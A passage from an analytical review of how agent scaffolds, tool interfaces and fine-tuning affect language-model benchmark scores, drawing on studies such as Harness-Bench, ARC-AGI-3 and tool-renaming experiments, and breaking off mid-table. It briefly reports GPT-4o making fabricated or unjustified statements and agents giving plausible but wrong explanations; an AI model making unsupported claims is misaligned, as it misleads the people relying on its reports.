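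Success was also unreliable. For ions and molecular structures, the probability that four to six attempts would all succeed was below 5%, even with a successful early start. For comparison, an agent that succeeds half the time has about a 6% chance of succeeding four times in a row.

Ríos-García and colleagues describe the inserted steps as an extreme form of scaffolding and conclude that the faults in reasoning come from the model. The results support a narrower conclusion, that a few good steps are not enough for these models to finish a difficult investigation. The paper reports how often the continued runs succeeded, but not whether their reasoning contained fewer faults. The late steps also had a large effect in both directions, so text from outside the model could largely determine the result. A scaffold that supplies nearly all the steps contains most of the answer, so it is a poor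 test of whether general instructions would help.

### Similar reasoning without a shared scaffold

The same reasoning patterns tended to be common or rare in all three models, which is the most important result for a claim about a shared interface. The rank correlation between the frequencies of the 18 coded patterns is about 0.89 for Claude and GPT-4o, and about 0.75 and 0.73 for GPT-OSS and each of the other two. The actual rates differed much more. Claude revised a belief after refutation in 41% of its traces, and GPT-OSS did so in 13%.

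All of those traces came from ReAct, so they can't show whether ReAct caused the similarity. Other measures compare ReAct with structured tool calling. Two experts marked good and bad steps by hand in 773 traces from Claude and GPT-4o, and most kinds of step differed more between the models than between the scaffolds. The experts marked 319 reasoning errors in Claude's traces with ReAct and 332 with structured tool calling. Agents in the two scaffolds also used similar mixes of tools.

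The scaffolds did change some behaviour. The experts marked 240 explicit plans by Claude with ReAct and only 34 with structured tool calling. For GPT-4o, they marked 139 fabricated or unjustified statements with ReAct and 28 with structured tool calling. A scaffold can evidently change how much a model plans aloud, or how often it makes unsupported statements, without fixing its other faults.

*Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (Li, Kargupta and colleagues, 2025) compares models without an agent scaffold. It lists 28 elements of reasoning drawn from cognitive science, such as breaking a problem into parts, checking a step and working backwards from a goal. GPT-4.1 scored each element as absent, partly present or clearly present in about 192,000 traces from 18 models. Sixteen of these models solved the same text problems, and the order of the elements by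 frequency was almost the same across these models, with a correlation of 0.92.

Some of that similarity may come from shared training, since six of the 16 text models are distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, which is also in the set. But people show much of the same pattern. Li and colleagues recorded volunteers thinking aloud on 30 problems that 15 of the text models also solved. Their published averages give a rank correlation of about 0.84 between the people and the models. The ranking may therefore reflect what the problems require, or which elements an annotator can easily recognise, as much as anything the models have in common.

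Similar reasoning among models that use a symbolic interface is weak evidence that the interface is responsible, because models can also reason alike in different scaffolds and without an agent scaffold. People also use the elements of reasoning in much the same order of frequency. An evaluator needs to code traces with and without the interface and compare how often each pattern occurs, because the ranking can stay the same while the rates change considerably.

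### Right answers with wrong mechanisms

Coding can show that an agent tested its idea without showing whether its explanation was true. Eulig (2026), in another paper titled *Position*, examined explanations directly, using a simulated light detector embedded in ice. Agents had to find a way to distinguish muons from electrons by the arrival times of the photons that each particle produces. One good measure is the fraction of photons that arrive very soon after the first:

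f(W) = (photons arriving within time W of the first) / (all photons detected)

The average was 0.37 for muons and 0.17 for electrons, with W set to one nanosecond and the particle passing 10 metres from the detector.

Three of the five Claude Opus 4.6 agents that received only an open question also computed a different fraction, using the first 20–25% of each event's own duration as the window. At 10 metres, this fraction averaged 0.92 for electrons and 0.69 for muons, which separated the particles well. The agents said that electrons produce a compact shower and so a sharper burst of early light, but the fixed window shows that muons have the sharper burst. Electron events scored higher because they contained about eight times as many photons. A few late photons stretched the event's duration, so most of the others fell in its first quarter. At 25 metres, where the photon counts were similar,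 both averages were 0.51 and the fraction no longer separated the particles.

Eulig calls this pattern "Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism". It appeared in 4 of 20 runs with Claude and 3 of 8 runs with two Gemini 2.5 models.

| What the prompt supplied | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Open question | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 |
| Five-step procedure | 0 of 5 | 2 of 2 |
| The correct measure | 0 of 5 | 0 of 2 |
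| Partly false background | 1 of 5 | 1 of 2 |

The five steps in the procedure were to plan, run simulations, refine the plots, challenge the conclusions and ground the final answer in results. The procedure appears to have helped Claude and harmed Gemini, but the Gemini models also ran in a different scaffold. Four of the five Claude agents that followed it settled on a photon count or a statistical classifier and gave no physical explanation. Under Eulig's rules, an answer without an explanation can't count as a wrong mechanism, so the count of zero wrong mechanisms does not show that the procedure improved Claude's understanding of the physics.

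The agents' responses to the partly false background show that an agent can handle evidence well at one step and badly at another. All five Claude agents correctly rejected a false claim about electrons after checking the data. One of them then defended its own measure by saying that muon arrival times spread over 10–15 nanoseconds, although its results at 10 metres showed a spread of 6.7 nanoseconds.

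Such errors are hard to spot from the style of a trace. Li and colleagues found that people's reasoning scored an average of 1.81 out of 2 for coherence when their answer was right and 1.02 when it was wrong. The gap for models was only 0.18.

Eulig proposes a check that doesn't depend on style, in which the evaluator uses the agent's explanation to predict the result in a setting the agent did not use to support it, then compares the prediction with the simulator's result. This caught four of the seven wrong mechanisms. Catching the other three required recalculating the fraction with a fixed window, which an evaluator can do only if the right measure is already known. Eulig coded all the runs alone and designed the checks afterwards, so their success rate on new cases is unknown. Passing the check also doesn't prove an explanation, since a wrong mechanism can lead to a correct prediction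 of the next result. But an evaluator could apply the check with and without a symbolic interface to see whether the interface improves explanations as well as scores.

### Guiding models with successful reasoning

Li and colleagues tested whether instructions on how to reason could improve a model's results. For each type of problem, they found the sequence of reasoning elements most strongly associated with correct answers. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 turn this sequence into written guidance, which they placed before the problem. For a dilemma, the guidance was to identify the competing positions, generate possible resolutions and then work out where each would lead.

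They tried this with 15 models on 50 problems from each of 11 types. The table groups the models by their accuracy without guidance and gives the average change in percentage points.

| Models | All problems | Open-ended problems |
|---|---|---|
| Five strongest | +5.3 | +9.7 |
| Five in the middle | +1.0 | +2.7 |
| Five weakest | −3.6 | +0.8 |

The strongest models gained most on dilemmas, at 18.8 points. Li and colleagues conclude that capable models have abilities they do not use unless prompted. This is plausible, but the grading may exaggerate the gain. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote both the guidance and the reference answers for problems without a checkable answer, so guided answers might have scored better partly because they resembled Claude's. The experiment also had no placebo prompt of similar length.

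These results do not directly conflict with those of Ríos-García and colleagues. Neither scaffold in the laboratory study included instructions on how to investigate, and the inserted steps were taken from particular solutions rather than written as general advice. Li and colleagues measured accuracy on self-contained problems, which did not require the model to run experiments and revise its ideas as results came in. In both studies, much also depended on the model, since the same guidance that helped the strongest models made the weakest less accurate.

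The conflict is with Ríos-García and colleagues' broader conclusion that work on scaffolds alone cannot repair the faults in reasoning. Their experiments did not include a scaffold designed to repair them. A direct test would compare their agents when given general guidance on testing hypotheses and using evidence with the same agents when given a control prompt of equal length. An annotator would code the traces without knowing which condition each came from.

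## How the scaffold's effect depends on the model

The written guidance that Li and colleagues tested helped strong models and harmed weak ones. But many engineers expect scaffolds to matter less as models improve, because a stronger model can do without help what a weaker one needs a scaffold to do. If they are right, a finding today that competence comes from the scaffold may not hold for next year's models. The evidence comes mostly from coding and office tasks, with one study of economic reasoning. None of these studies tests a full symbolic interface, although experiments that rename a model's tools come close.

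### Two ways of counting success

*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in seven scaffolds on 274 business, research and software tasks. A program graded the files that each agent left behind. Each task had three to seven weighted parts, and the score was the sum of the weights of the parts that passed every check. In one example, an agent cleaned sales data correctly but wrote a faulty report, so it lost 0.21 and scored 0.79.

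They used these scores to calculate the share of tasks on which each configuration scored at least 0.80 and the share on which it earned full credit. For each model, they then calculated the standard deviation of each share across the seven scaffolds and compared it with the model's average score. The rank correlation was −0.73 for scores of at least 0.80, meaning that stronger models varied less, and +0.16 for full credit.

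The first figure supports the view that scaffolds matter less to stronger models. The best model averaged only 71 out of 100, so a ceiling on the scores does not explain this result. The second figure is inconclusive, because with ten models a correlation of +0.16 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.5 to +0.7. Each combination also ran only once. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, for example, two scaffolds differed by 4.0 points in full credit, with a 95% interval from −0.4 to 8.4. The gap between the best and worst scaffold was only 4 to 6 points for four of the ten models, so luck may account for much of the difference between scaffolds on those models and hide a real relationship.

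For some strong models, how often they earned full credit depended on the scaffold. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average score, yet it earned full credit on 23% of tasks in Claude Code and 32% in Hermes. GLM-5.3 ranged from 22% in Codex to 36% in OpenCode. A strong model may do most of a job in any scaffold and still leave something out. In a task on reviewing expense claims, 64 of the 70 configurations got the main rulings right, but 21 failed to cite an exception that applied.

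### Strong models in plain scaffolds

The blog post *Smart models probably don't need their own harness* (micjm, November 2026) reanalyses coding results published by the software company Ramp. Ramp ran models in their developers' own scaffolds, called native scaffolds, and in a generic scaffold that offers only a command line. For 13 models, micjm compared the change in score between the two scaffolds with the model's position on a general ability index from the company Artificial Analysis. The table shows the three largest losses and the three best results.

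| Model | Ability index | Native scaffold | Generic scaffold | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 21 | 52.4% | 42.6% | −9.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 42 | 70.4% | 60.6% | −9.8 |
| Grok 4.7 | 35 | 64.4% | 55.4% | −9.0 |
| Muse Wonder | 41 | 58.6% | 57.8% | −0.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | 62 | 73.4% | 73.0% | −0.4 |
| Opus 5.5 | 52 | 67.8% | 71.2% | +3.4 |

Stronger models tended to lose less, but the trend is only borderline significant (p = 0.051) and explains just 30% of the variance. Terra and Muse Wonder have almost the same ability index, yet one lost 9.8 points and the other 0.8. The developer may matter as much as the model's strength. OpenAI models had two of the three largest losses, and Anthropic models had the two best results. The native scaffolds also differ in quality, so a small loss could mean that the native scaffold adds little.

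Naresh Jain compared a strong and a cheap model on one programming task, with ten runs in each condition. According to Foma's *Harnesses pay where models vary* (2026), an account written by an AI agent, the models had to build a web service that passed 178 hidden tests. In half the runs, a scaffold supplied exact specifications with worked examples and a procedure for checking the service against them.

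| Model | Successful runs without the scaffold | Successful runs with it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 3 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The improvement for Luna is too large to be due to chance. For Sol, the scaffold multiplied the number of tokens by about 10.5 and raised the cost of an attempt from $0.41 to $2.68 without improving the success rate. But Sol succeeded every time without the scaffold, so this task could not have shown a gain, though a harder one might have.

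Luna's rejected runs still passed 94.8% of the functional checks. Their errors were in details, such as returning the wrong status code after a timeout or adding an unexpected header to a message. The specifications and checks probably fixed these details without improving Luna's reasoning about the problem, though Jain did not test the two separately.

### Effects that change direction

Even a strong model can score much lower in one scaffold than in another. On GAIA, the strongest Claude model had one of the largest gaps between scaffolds. On the separate set of 26 *Harness-Bench* tasks that involve images or other non-text material, Kimi-K3 averaged 28.1 in Codex and 72.7 in OpenClaw, although its scores on the general tasks varied by less than 10 points across scaffolds.

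Singh found that the same instruction can help one model and harm another. Singh tested two models on eight questions about Hotelling's model of competition, in which firms choose locations along a line and then set prices. GPT-4.1-mini is a standard model, while GPT-5-mini reasons at length before it answers. GPT-5.2 graded the 720 answers from 0 to 10. Without added instructions, GPT-4.1-mini averaged 6.25 and GPT-5-mini averaged 6.55. The table shows how four instructions changed these averages.

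| Instruction | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Choose an analytical framework and commit to it | +0.21 | −0.63 |
| State principles, make predictions, then decide | −0.40 | +0.31 |
| Find and resolve contradictions | −0.27 | −0.76 |
| Argue against the conclusion, then defend or revise it | −0.57 | −1.47 |

Singh suggests that GPT-5-mini already deliberates internally, so a forced commitment interferes with that deliberation, while the three-phase procedure gives it a useful order. The experiment did not test this explanation. The two models differ in more than their reasoning training, and both come from OpenAI. The evidence for a reversal is stronger for the three-phase procedure (p = 0.002) than for commitment (p = 0.040). The commitment result would not remain significant after correcting for the four instructions tested. Still, an evaluator who tested only one of these models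 would have chosen the wrong instruction for the other.

In *Just a Wrapper?*, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues compared scaffolds using data from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which covers 18 models. On GAIA, moving from a general scaffold to a specialised research scaffold made some models more accurate and others less. On ScienceAgentBench, a test of scientific programming, a scaffold that lets the model debug its own code made every model more accurate and cheaper to run. Whether a scaffold helps all models or only some therefore depends partly on the task. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that some scaffolds may work best with a small budget and others with a large one, but they lack the data to separate the effects of a scaffold's components.

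The claim that scaffolds explain more of the variance than models do comes from an analysis that holds cost constant. Stronger models tend to cost more, so holding cost constant may remove some of the model's contribution from the comparison.

### Training on traces from one scaffold

Developers often train models on traces recorded in particular scaffolds, so the model and the scaffold may not be the independent factors that a crossed design treats them as. A good result in a familiar scaffold reflects the scaffold's design, the model's ability and the model's practice in that scaffold. Gundlach and colleagues noticed that Claude models did exceptionally well in Claude Code and speculate that Anthropic trains the models inside it, but they cannot tell from their data whether this explains the result.

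Qwen3.8-27B illustrates a mismatch between model and scaffold, with an average score in *Harness-Bench* of 65.1 in OpenCode and 25.9 in Goose. OpenCode has a tool for reading files, while in Goose the model must read text files through the command line. In the 261 Goose traces that Yao and colleagues inspected, Qwen called unavailable tools 69 times, and 68 of those calls were for a file-reading tool. Other models switched to the command line. Qwen made these calls on only 33 tasks, so they cannot explain the whole gap. On other tasks in Goose, Qwen worked out the key decisions but never wrote the required files.

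Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*, compared Qwen models before and after fine-tuning (further training on new examples, here mostly traces of agents fixing software). The table gives the percentage of SWE-bench Verified tasks that each model solved, with the original models in italics.

| Model | Source of the fine-tuning traces | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent |
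|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Qwen3-32B* | – | 29.0 | 23.2 | 18.4 | 8.0 |
| SWE-Lego | OpenHands | 52.6 | 44.2 | 8.4 | 37.6 |
| SERA | Another pipeline | 54.2 | 33.4 | 35.8 | 26.4 |
| Nex-N1 | Several formats | 50.5 | 50.8 | 26.2 | 15.6 |
| *Qwen3-30B-A3B* | – | 25.2 | 26.8 | 27.6 | 14.0 |
| Nebius | OpenHands | 49.7 | 46.0 | 35.8 | 20.4 |

The gap between the best and worst scaffold was 14 to 21 points for the original models and 28 to 44 points for the fine-tuned ones. Thangarajah and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning created the differences between scaffolds, which is too strong because higher scores leave room for larger gaps. Qwen3-32B scored 72% lower in its worst scaffold than in its best, a larger proportional drop than for SERA (51%) or Nex-N1 (69%), both built from it. The OpenHands scores for all four fine-tuned models come from earlier publications, so these models' drops in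 other scaffolds may partly reflect different test conditions.

Much of what the models learned did transfer. In 15 of the 16 comparisons, the fine-tuned model beat the original in the same scaffold. SWE-Lego even gained more in mini-SWE-agent (29.6 points) than in OpenHands (23.6), where its training traces came from. The exception is SWE-Lego in OpenCode, where the scaffold could not parse the model's tool calls. Most of those runs contained no usable action, so the 8.4% result is a poor measure of the model's ability to repair code.

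A second experiment gives a cleaner comparison because Thangarajah and colleagues ran every configuration themselves. They fine-tuned Qwen3-Coder-30B on 576 successful runs they had recorded of GLM-4.7 in Claude Code.

| Scaffold | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (training scaffold) | 42.8% | 52.8% | +10.0 |
| OpenCode | 46.0% | 47.6% | +1.6 |
| mini-SWE-agent | 35.4% | 39.2% | +3.8 |

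The paper attributes the gains outside Claude Code to a general skill in planning. Some skill may have transferred, but the gain in OpenCode was only eight tasks out of 500, a difference that rerunning the same model could easily produce. Most of the improvement appeared only in Claude Code, the scaffold used in training. The best scaffold also changed, from OpenCode before fine-tuning to Claude Code afterwards. Two crossed studies could therefore disagree about the best scaffold because one tested the model before fine-tuning and the other after.

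### Renaming the tools

Moving a model to another scaffold changes its prompts, tools and formats all at once. In *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) renamed the actions in 16 test environments but left the tasks, the effects of each action and the written descriptions unchanged. One version used synonyms, such as "press" for "click", and the other used meaningless symbols. Because the prompt still explains the actions, an agent that has learned what they do should cope with either version, while one that has memorised the commands should do worse.

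The researchers fine-tuned several models on traces with the original names. The table shows how much higher the fine-tuned Qwen3-8B scored than the original model under each set of names.

| Environment | Original names | Synonyms | Meaningless symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | +5.0 | −10.5 | −14.5 |
| SciWorld (simple science experiments) | +26.1 | +11.8 | +8.7 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | +75.7 | +67.1 | +70.1 |

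In WebShop, most of the gain from fine-tuning remained after the commands were renamed, so the model had learned something about shopping that did not depend on the commands. In SciWorld, less than half remained. In ALFWorld, the fine-tuned model did worse with the new names than the model had before fine-tuning. Traces show that this happened because fine-tuned agents kept writing "go to" after the command had become "navigate to", even when the environment repeatedly rejected the action as invalid.

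The comparison with the original model is essential, because renaming can make a task harder for anyone. The effect of habit is the extra loss that the fine-tuned model suffers:

habit = (F_old − F_new) − (O_old − O_new)

F is the fine-tuned model's score and O is the original model's, each measured with the old or new names. For SciWorld with synonyms, this gives (86.2 − 67.1) − (60.1 − 55.3) = 14.3, so 14.3 of the 26.1 points gained through fine-tuning depended on the familiar names.

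Gu and colleagues write that models without this fine-tuning remain largely stable, but there are exceptions such as GPT-5-mini, whose score in one version of WebShop fell from 36.2 to 1.25 with meaningless symbols. They did not fine-tune GPT-5-mini, but OpenAI does not publish all of the model's training data. An evaluator therefore cannot assume that a commercial model was never trained on a similar interface.

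They also propose a direct measure of habit, called Interface Reliance. The environment offers each action under both its old name and a synonym, and the experimenter counts how often the agent uses each:

IR = exp[ (1/K) Σ log( (n_old + 1) / (n_new + 1) ) ]

K is the number of tasks, and the sum runs over all of them. An agent that uses the old name nine times and the new one once in every task scores 10/2 = 5, and an agent with no preference scores 1. A 13-billion-parameter version of AgentLM, a Llama 2 model fine-tuned on traces, scored 15.5 on ALFWorld and 1.0 on WebShop, which suggests it had no preference on WebShop. But when Gu and colleagues replaced the old names in WebShop, the WebShop score of an AgentLM model of about the same size fell from 61.2 to below 5. A model can show no preference between two names and still fail when the familiar one is missing, so the preference measure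 cannot replace the renaming test.

### Training models to ignore the names

If habit causes the failures, further training should be able to remove it. Tajdini, Kaur and Qi (2026), in *One Task, Many Interfaces*, show each training example to the model through two interfaces. One gives the tools neutral names such as "function_01". The other gives them different names in a different order and adds inferior copies of each tool. The experimenters know which tools correspond, so they can penalise the model when its choices differ between the two. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

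D(p‖q) = Σ p(a) log[ p(a) / q(a) ]

Here q(a) is the probability of choosing action a through the first interface, and p(a) is the probability of choosing the equivalent action through the second. If the model chooses between two tools with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 through the first interface and 0.5 and 0.5 through the second, the penalty is about 0.22. The penalty is 0 if the probabilities match. A separate part of the training objective rewards correct calls, so the model cannot do well by making the same mistake through both interfaces.

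Tajdini and colleagues tested two small Qwen models on changes not used in training, including typing errors, distracting tools and new tools that did the same job faster or at lower cost. The table shows average accuracy.

| Training and names | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training, original names | 40.6% | 76.4% |
| Standard training, neutral names in the test | 49.5% | 73.4% |
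| Training on varied interfaces, neutral names | 54.2% | 79.7% |
| The same training with the penalty | 56.1% | 80.7% |

The penalty added only 1 or 2 points to what varied training had achieved, and each result comes from a single training run. Neutral names alone helped one model and hurt the other.

A test with AgentLM-7B is more informative about where competence comes from. Renaming the actions "search" and "click" to "find" and "press" reduced the model's WebShop score from 78.9 to 5.5. Tajdini and colleagues then trained it to act under neutral names as it already did under the original ones, and its score with "find" and "press" rose to 76.0. The training used the model's own earlier behaviour and no new demonstrations, so the model must already have had most of the skill it failed to show after the renaming. Names still influenced it, however, and it scored 0 both before and after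 this training when the experimenters swapped them so that each name suggested the other action.

### One model in eight configurations

Developers can also vary the interfaces during training. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model whose training tasks included many environments, tool definitions and formats. The company tested the model with the same settings and tasks in eight configurations, including three modes of its own scaffold.

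| Scaffold | DeepSWE v1.1 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE | 74.2% | 90.3% |
| DeepSeek, minimal mode | 72.6% | 90.6% |
| DeepSeek, standard mode | 70.5% | 85.8% |
| Claude Code | 69.8% | 88.0% |
| DeepSeek, PTC mode | 67.6% | 85.8% |
| Pi | 66.2% | 86.1% |
| Codex | 65.6% | 84.1% |
| OpenCode | 65.5% | 85.0% |

DeepSeek-AI concludes that the model's abilities transfer well and credits the varied training data. The model worked in every scaffold, and its score never collapsed as SWE-Lego's did in OpenCode. But the experiment has no comparison model trained without the varied data, so it cannot show that the data caused the transfer. The remaining gaps between scaffolds are also large enough to change how the model ranks against others. On DeepSWE, a set of software engineering tasks, DeepSeek-AI lists Opus 5 at 74.0% and Kimi K3 at 67.5%. DeepSeek's model would rank above both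 with its mini-SWE score and below both with its OpenCode score.

The best scaffold for this model also depends on the tasks. The model did better in mini-SWE-agent than in OpenCode on DeepSWE, but Liu and Han found the opposite on their hard bug-fixing problems.

### Testing a symbolic interface

To find out what a symbolic interface contributes, a tester should include models that were never trained on it. The clearest comparison uses the same model before and after training on the interface's traces. This is possible with open models, whose developers often release both versions. Outsiders usually can't check what a commercial model was trained on, but they can test it with an unpublished interface written after its training ended.

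The tester should also rename the interface's symbols and keep their definitions. In a chemistry interface, a command such as "add_bond" can become "join" or "op_7" without changing the chemistry. But the letter C for carbon is the field's own notation, and replacing it would also remove knowledge that a chemist would be expected to use. The tester should therefore rename the commands first and test changes to the field's notation separately. Using several sets of names is safer than using one, because the choice of replacement words strongly affected results in the Blocksworld experiments. The tester should also check the traces for how often a model writes a command that no longer exists, since those errors come from habit and not from poor reasoning about the subject.

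The results should include the interaction, with a score for every pair of model and interface. A single percentage is not enough, because one unusual model can change it completely. Splitting the variance of the average scores in *Harness-Bench* gives these shares for the same seven scaffolds:

| Models included | Model | Scaffold | Interaction and rerun noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 51% | 11% | 38% |
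| Without Qwen3.8-27B | 71% | 11% | 17% |
| Without Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B | 31% | 28% | 41% |

Qwen3.8-27B's failures in Goose and Nanobot account for much of the interaction in the first row. The eight models remaining in the last row are similar in strength, so the model's share is smaller, as it was with Liu and Han's models.

As a more practical measure of the interaction, Yao and colleagues also chose a scaffold for each model using some of the tasks, then compared the results on the remaining tasks with those from a single scaffold chosen for all the models. Choosing a scaffold for each model raised the full-credit rate by 2.5 to 2.7 points but changed the average score by less than 0.2. The same comparison for a symbolic interface would show whether its best version for one model is also good enough for the others.

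## What an evaluator can credit to the model

A model can score very differently in different scaffolds, and an evaluator has to decide what each score is evidence of. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one setup and 98.6% in another on ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation. The games come without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal by playing, and people can solve all of them. The evidence on assigning credit comes from these games, coding agents and safety questionnaires, and none of it concerns a symbolic interface for a specialist field.

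### Two scores for one model

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes both setups. The standard setup gives models from every developer the same minimal interface and lets each model decide what to keep in its visible notes. The Provider Adapter uses features that a developer designed for its own models. For Astra, the adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long histories.

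OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why this matters, using the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. The standard setup discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move. Sol could see its past moves and brief notes on them, but not the plans behind them. It also lost the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. Because OpenAI trains its models to keep their reasoning during a task, discarding it meant Sol had to work out the game again at every turn. With the two settings on, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as many tokens.

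Astra's scores on the semi-private games, which ARC Prize does not publish, were:

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The scores compare the model's efficiency with a human baseline, so 62.7% is not the share of games that Astra solved. Each figure comes from a single run, according to ARC Prize's testing policy. The bottom row is puzzling because Astra should have had little hidden reasoning to preserve with reasoning effort set to none, yet the adapter still raised its score by 61.5 points. Compaction may explain much of that gain, but ARC Prize gives no separate results for the two features.

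ARC Prize publishes both scores because it wants to know how models compare through an identical interface and how well a model does with the context management its developer built for it. Astra's 62.7% in the standard setup can be compared with other models' scores. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in that setup, so replacing Sol with Astra added about 55 points without changing the scaffold. The 98.6% supports the claim that Astra can learn these games almost perfectly with its developer's features on.

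Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8% are not comparable because they come from different setups. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the news site's own launch coverage compared them. But its headline overstates the scaffold's role, because at maximum effort, changing the scaffold added 36 points to Astra's score, less than the 55 points from changing the model.

Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the later GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in the standard setup and 100% with the adapter. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the standard setup with 81.2%. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, evidently with an adapter, so which of the two models scores higher depends on the setup. But Astra's lead with an adapter is only 2.3 points and could be due to luck.

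### Three positions on credit

The most cautious position is to credit only the configuration. Zhang and colleagues point out that people read the same score as a property of the model, the benchmark or the whole agent, and argue that only the last reading is well defined. A buyer needs that reading, but it doesn't help an engineer who has to choose a model before building a scaffold.

In its standard setup, ARC Prize instead credits the model with what it does in a plain scaffold common to all models. The Decoder reports that the aim is to measure the model's intelligence, not that of the people who built a system for the task. But a common scaffold may suit some models better than others. Discarding hidden reasoning, for example, is a greater handicap for a model trained to rely on it. When OpenAI published Sol's higher score, ARC Prize replied that a standardised approach without provider-specific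 settings keeps comparisons fair, according to The Decoder. That approach does keep comparisons uniform, but they may still be unfair to models that the scaffold suits less well.

Others credit the model with the best result it gets with any scaffold, since failing with one scaffold does not prove that the model lacks an ability. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source scaffold, reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3 with that scaffold, compared with an official score of 30.16%, and describes the difference as intelligence "left on the table". But the official score comes from games that are not public, so Strands probably used the public ones, which anyone can study while building a scaffold. The best known result also depends on how many scaffolds people have tried, and picking the highest of many noisy scores overstates the model's ability.

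The right position depends on the decision. A hospital buying a diagnostic system should judge the configuration it will use. A common scaffold is better for comparing models, if the evaluator repeats the comparison in at least one other scaffold. When the question is whether a model could do something dangerous, its best result matters most, because an attacker can choose the scaffold. The evaluator then also has to check that the scaffold did not supply the ability.

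### Releasing an ability or supplying it

The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, what a speaker knows, from performance, what the speaker does on a particular occasion. A fluent speaker who stumbles when tired still knows the language. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) defines a capability similarly, as something a model would usually succeed at if it tried, unless background conditions were unfavourable. Losing its plans after every move is plausibly an unfavourable condition for a model. On that view, the standard setup prevented Astra from showing some of its competence, and the adapter allowed it to do so.

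A scaffold supplies the ability when it contributes the steps that the task was meant to test. The Decoder describes tests with Duke University in which a hand-made scaffold took Claude Opus 4.6 to 97.1% on a game the scaffold's builders knew and left it at 0% on an unfamiliar one. The builders had put their understanding of the known game into the scaffold. ARC-AGI-3 tests the ability to learn new games, so the 97.1% is not evidence that Opus had that ability.

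Noqta reports that François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, would forbid scaffolds "custom-made to solve the benchmark" and allow general settings available to every customer. The rule is easy to apply, but it concerns the purpose of the help rather than its content, so it would allow a general web search even though the search can return the answer.

A more direct test is to give the same help to a weaker model. With its reasoning preserved and its history compacted, Sol scored 38.3% on the public games. With the adapter, Astra scored at least 96.7% on the semi-private games. The games differ, but ARC Prize treats a difference of up to 15 points between the two sets as good agreement, and this gap is at least 58 points. These features therefore don't solve the games by themselves. Some doubt remains because ARC Prize can't see the reasoning state that the adapter preserves, so it can't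 confirm that the state contains only the model's own work.

In its notes, Astra also recorded objects, rules and plans in a compact algebraic shorthand, which a symbolic interface would normally provide. The plan "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", for example, lists changes to two coloured mechanisms in order. Nobody had given Astra this notation, so an evaluator can credit it to the model. ARC Prize did not test Astra without the notation, so it is unclear whether it helped.

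Tools also make it harder to divide credit between the model and the scaffold. In a separate scaffold called PRO-LONG, Astra could run code, and for one maze game it wrote programs to find routes, handle combat and predict the movements of patrols. ARC Prize attributes these results to the model and its tools together. An evaluator can be a little more specific and credit Astra with choosing and writing the algorithms, which the computer then ran. Success in PRO-LONG is evidence that Astra can program a search, but not that it could carry out the same search without running code.

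### Testing the case for disclosure

Zhang and colleagues argue that nobody can validly compare models on long tasks unless the developers disclose their scaffolds. A valid comparison would either run every model in one specified scaffold or vary the scaffold systematically and report its effect. They don't want everyone to adopt a single scaffold, because any standard choice will affect some models differently from others.

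Their theoretical argument treats an agent as a feedback loop. If s_t is the full state of the work at step t, the model chooses its next action from

a_t ~ π(· | c(s_t))

where c(s_t) is the part of the state that the scaffold puts in the prompt. The model has no other access to what has happened. Zhang and colleagues infer that three properties belong to the scaffold. Stability means that the work is not expected to move away from its goal. Context drift is the rate at which relevant information leaves the prompt, and control lag is the number of steps between the detection of a fault and the arrival of a correction at the model.

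The equation shows that a model can't respond to information it never receives, but recovery from errors depends on the model as well as the scaffold. In Yao and colleagues' Goose traces, Qwen3.8-27B kept calling a missing file-reading tool, while other models coped without it.

For evidence, Zhang and colleagues cite results on SWE-bench Pro, a set of coding tasks. Six leading models scored within 4.9 points of one another in one scaffold, whereas Claude Opus 4.5 gained 9.5 points when it was moved from that scaffold to Claude Code (45.9% to 55.4%). The comparison is striking, but only one model was moved between scaffolds.

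The thesis that scaffolds often matter more than models also has stronger and weaker versions. In one, the scaffold accounts for variance "comparable to or larger than" the model's. In another, the scaffold and the interaction together account for more variance than the model, which is easier to satisfy because it credits the whole interaction to the scaffold. Zhang and colleagues propose a stricter test that uses the ratio of scaffold variance to model variance described earlier.

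The ARC-AGI-3 scores allow a small test of this kind. The adapter figures are those on ARC Prize's results page.

| Model | Standard setup | Developer's adapter |
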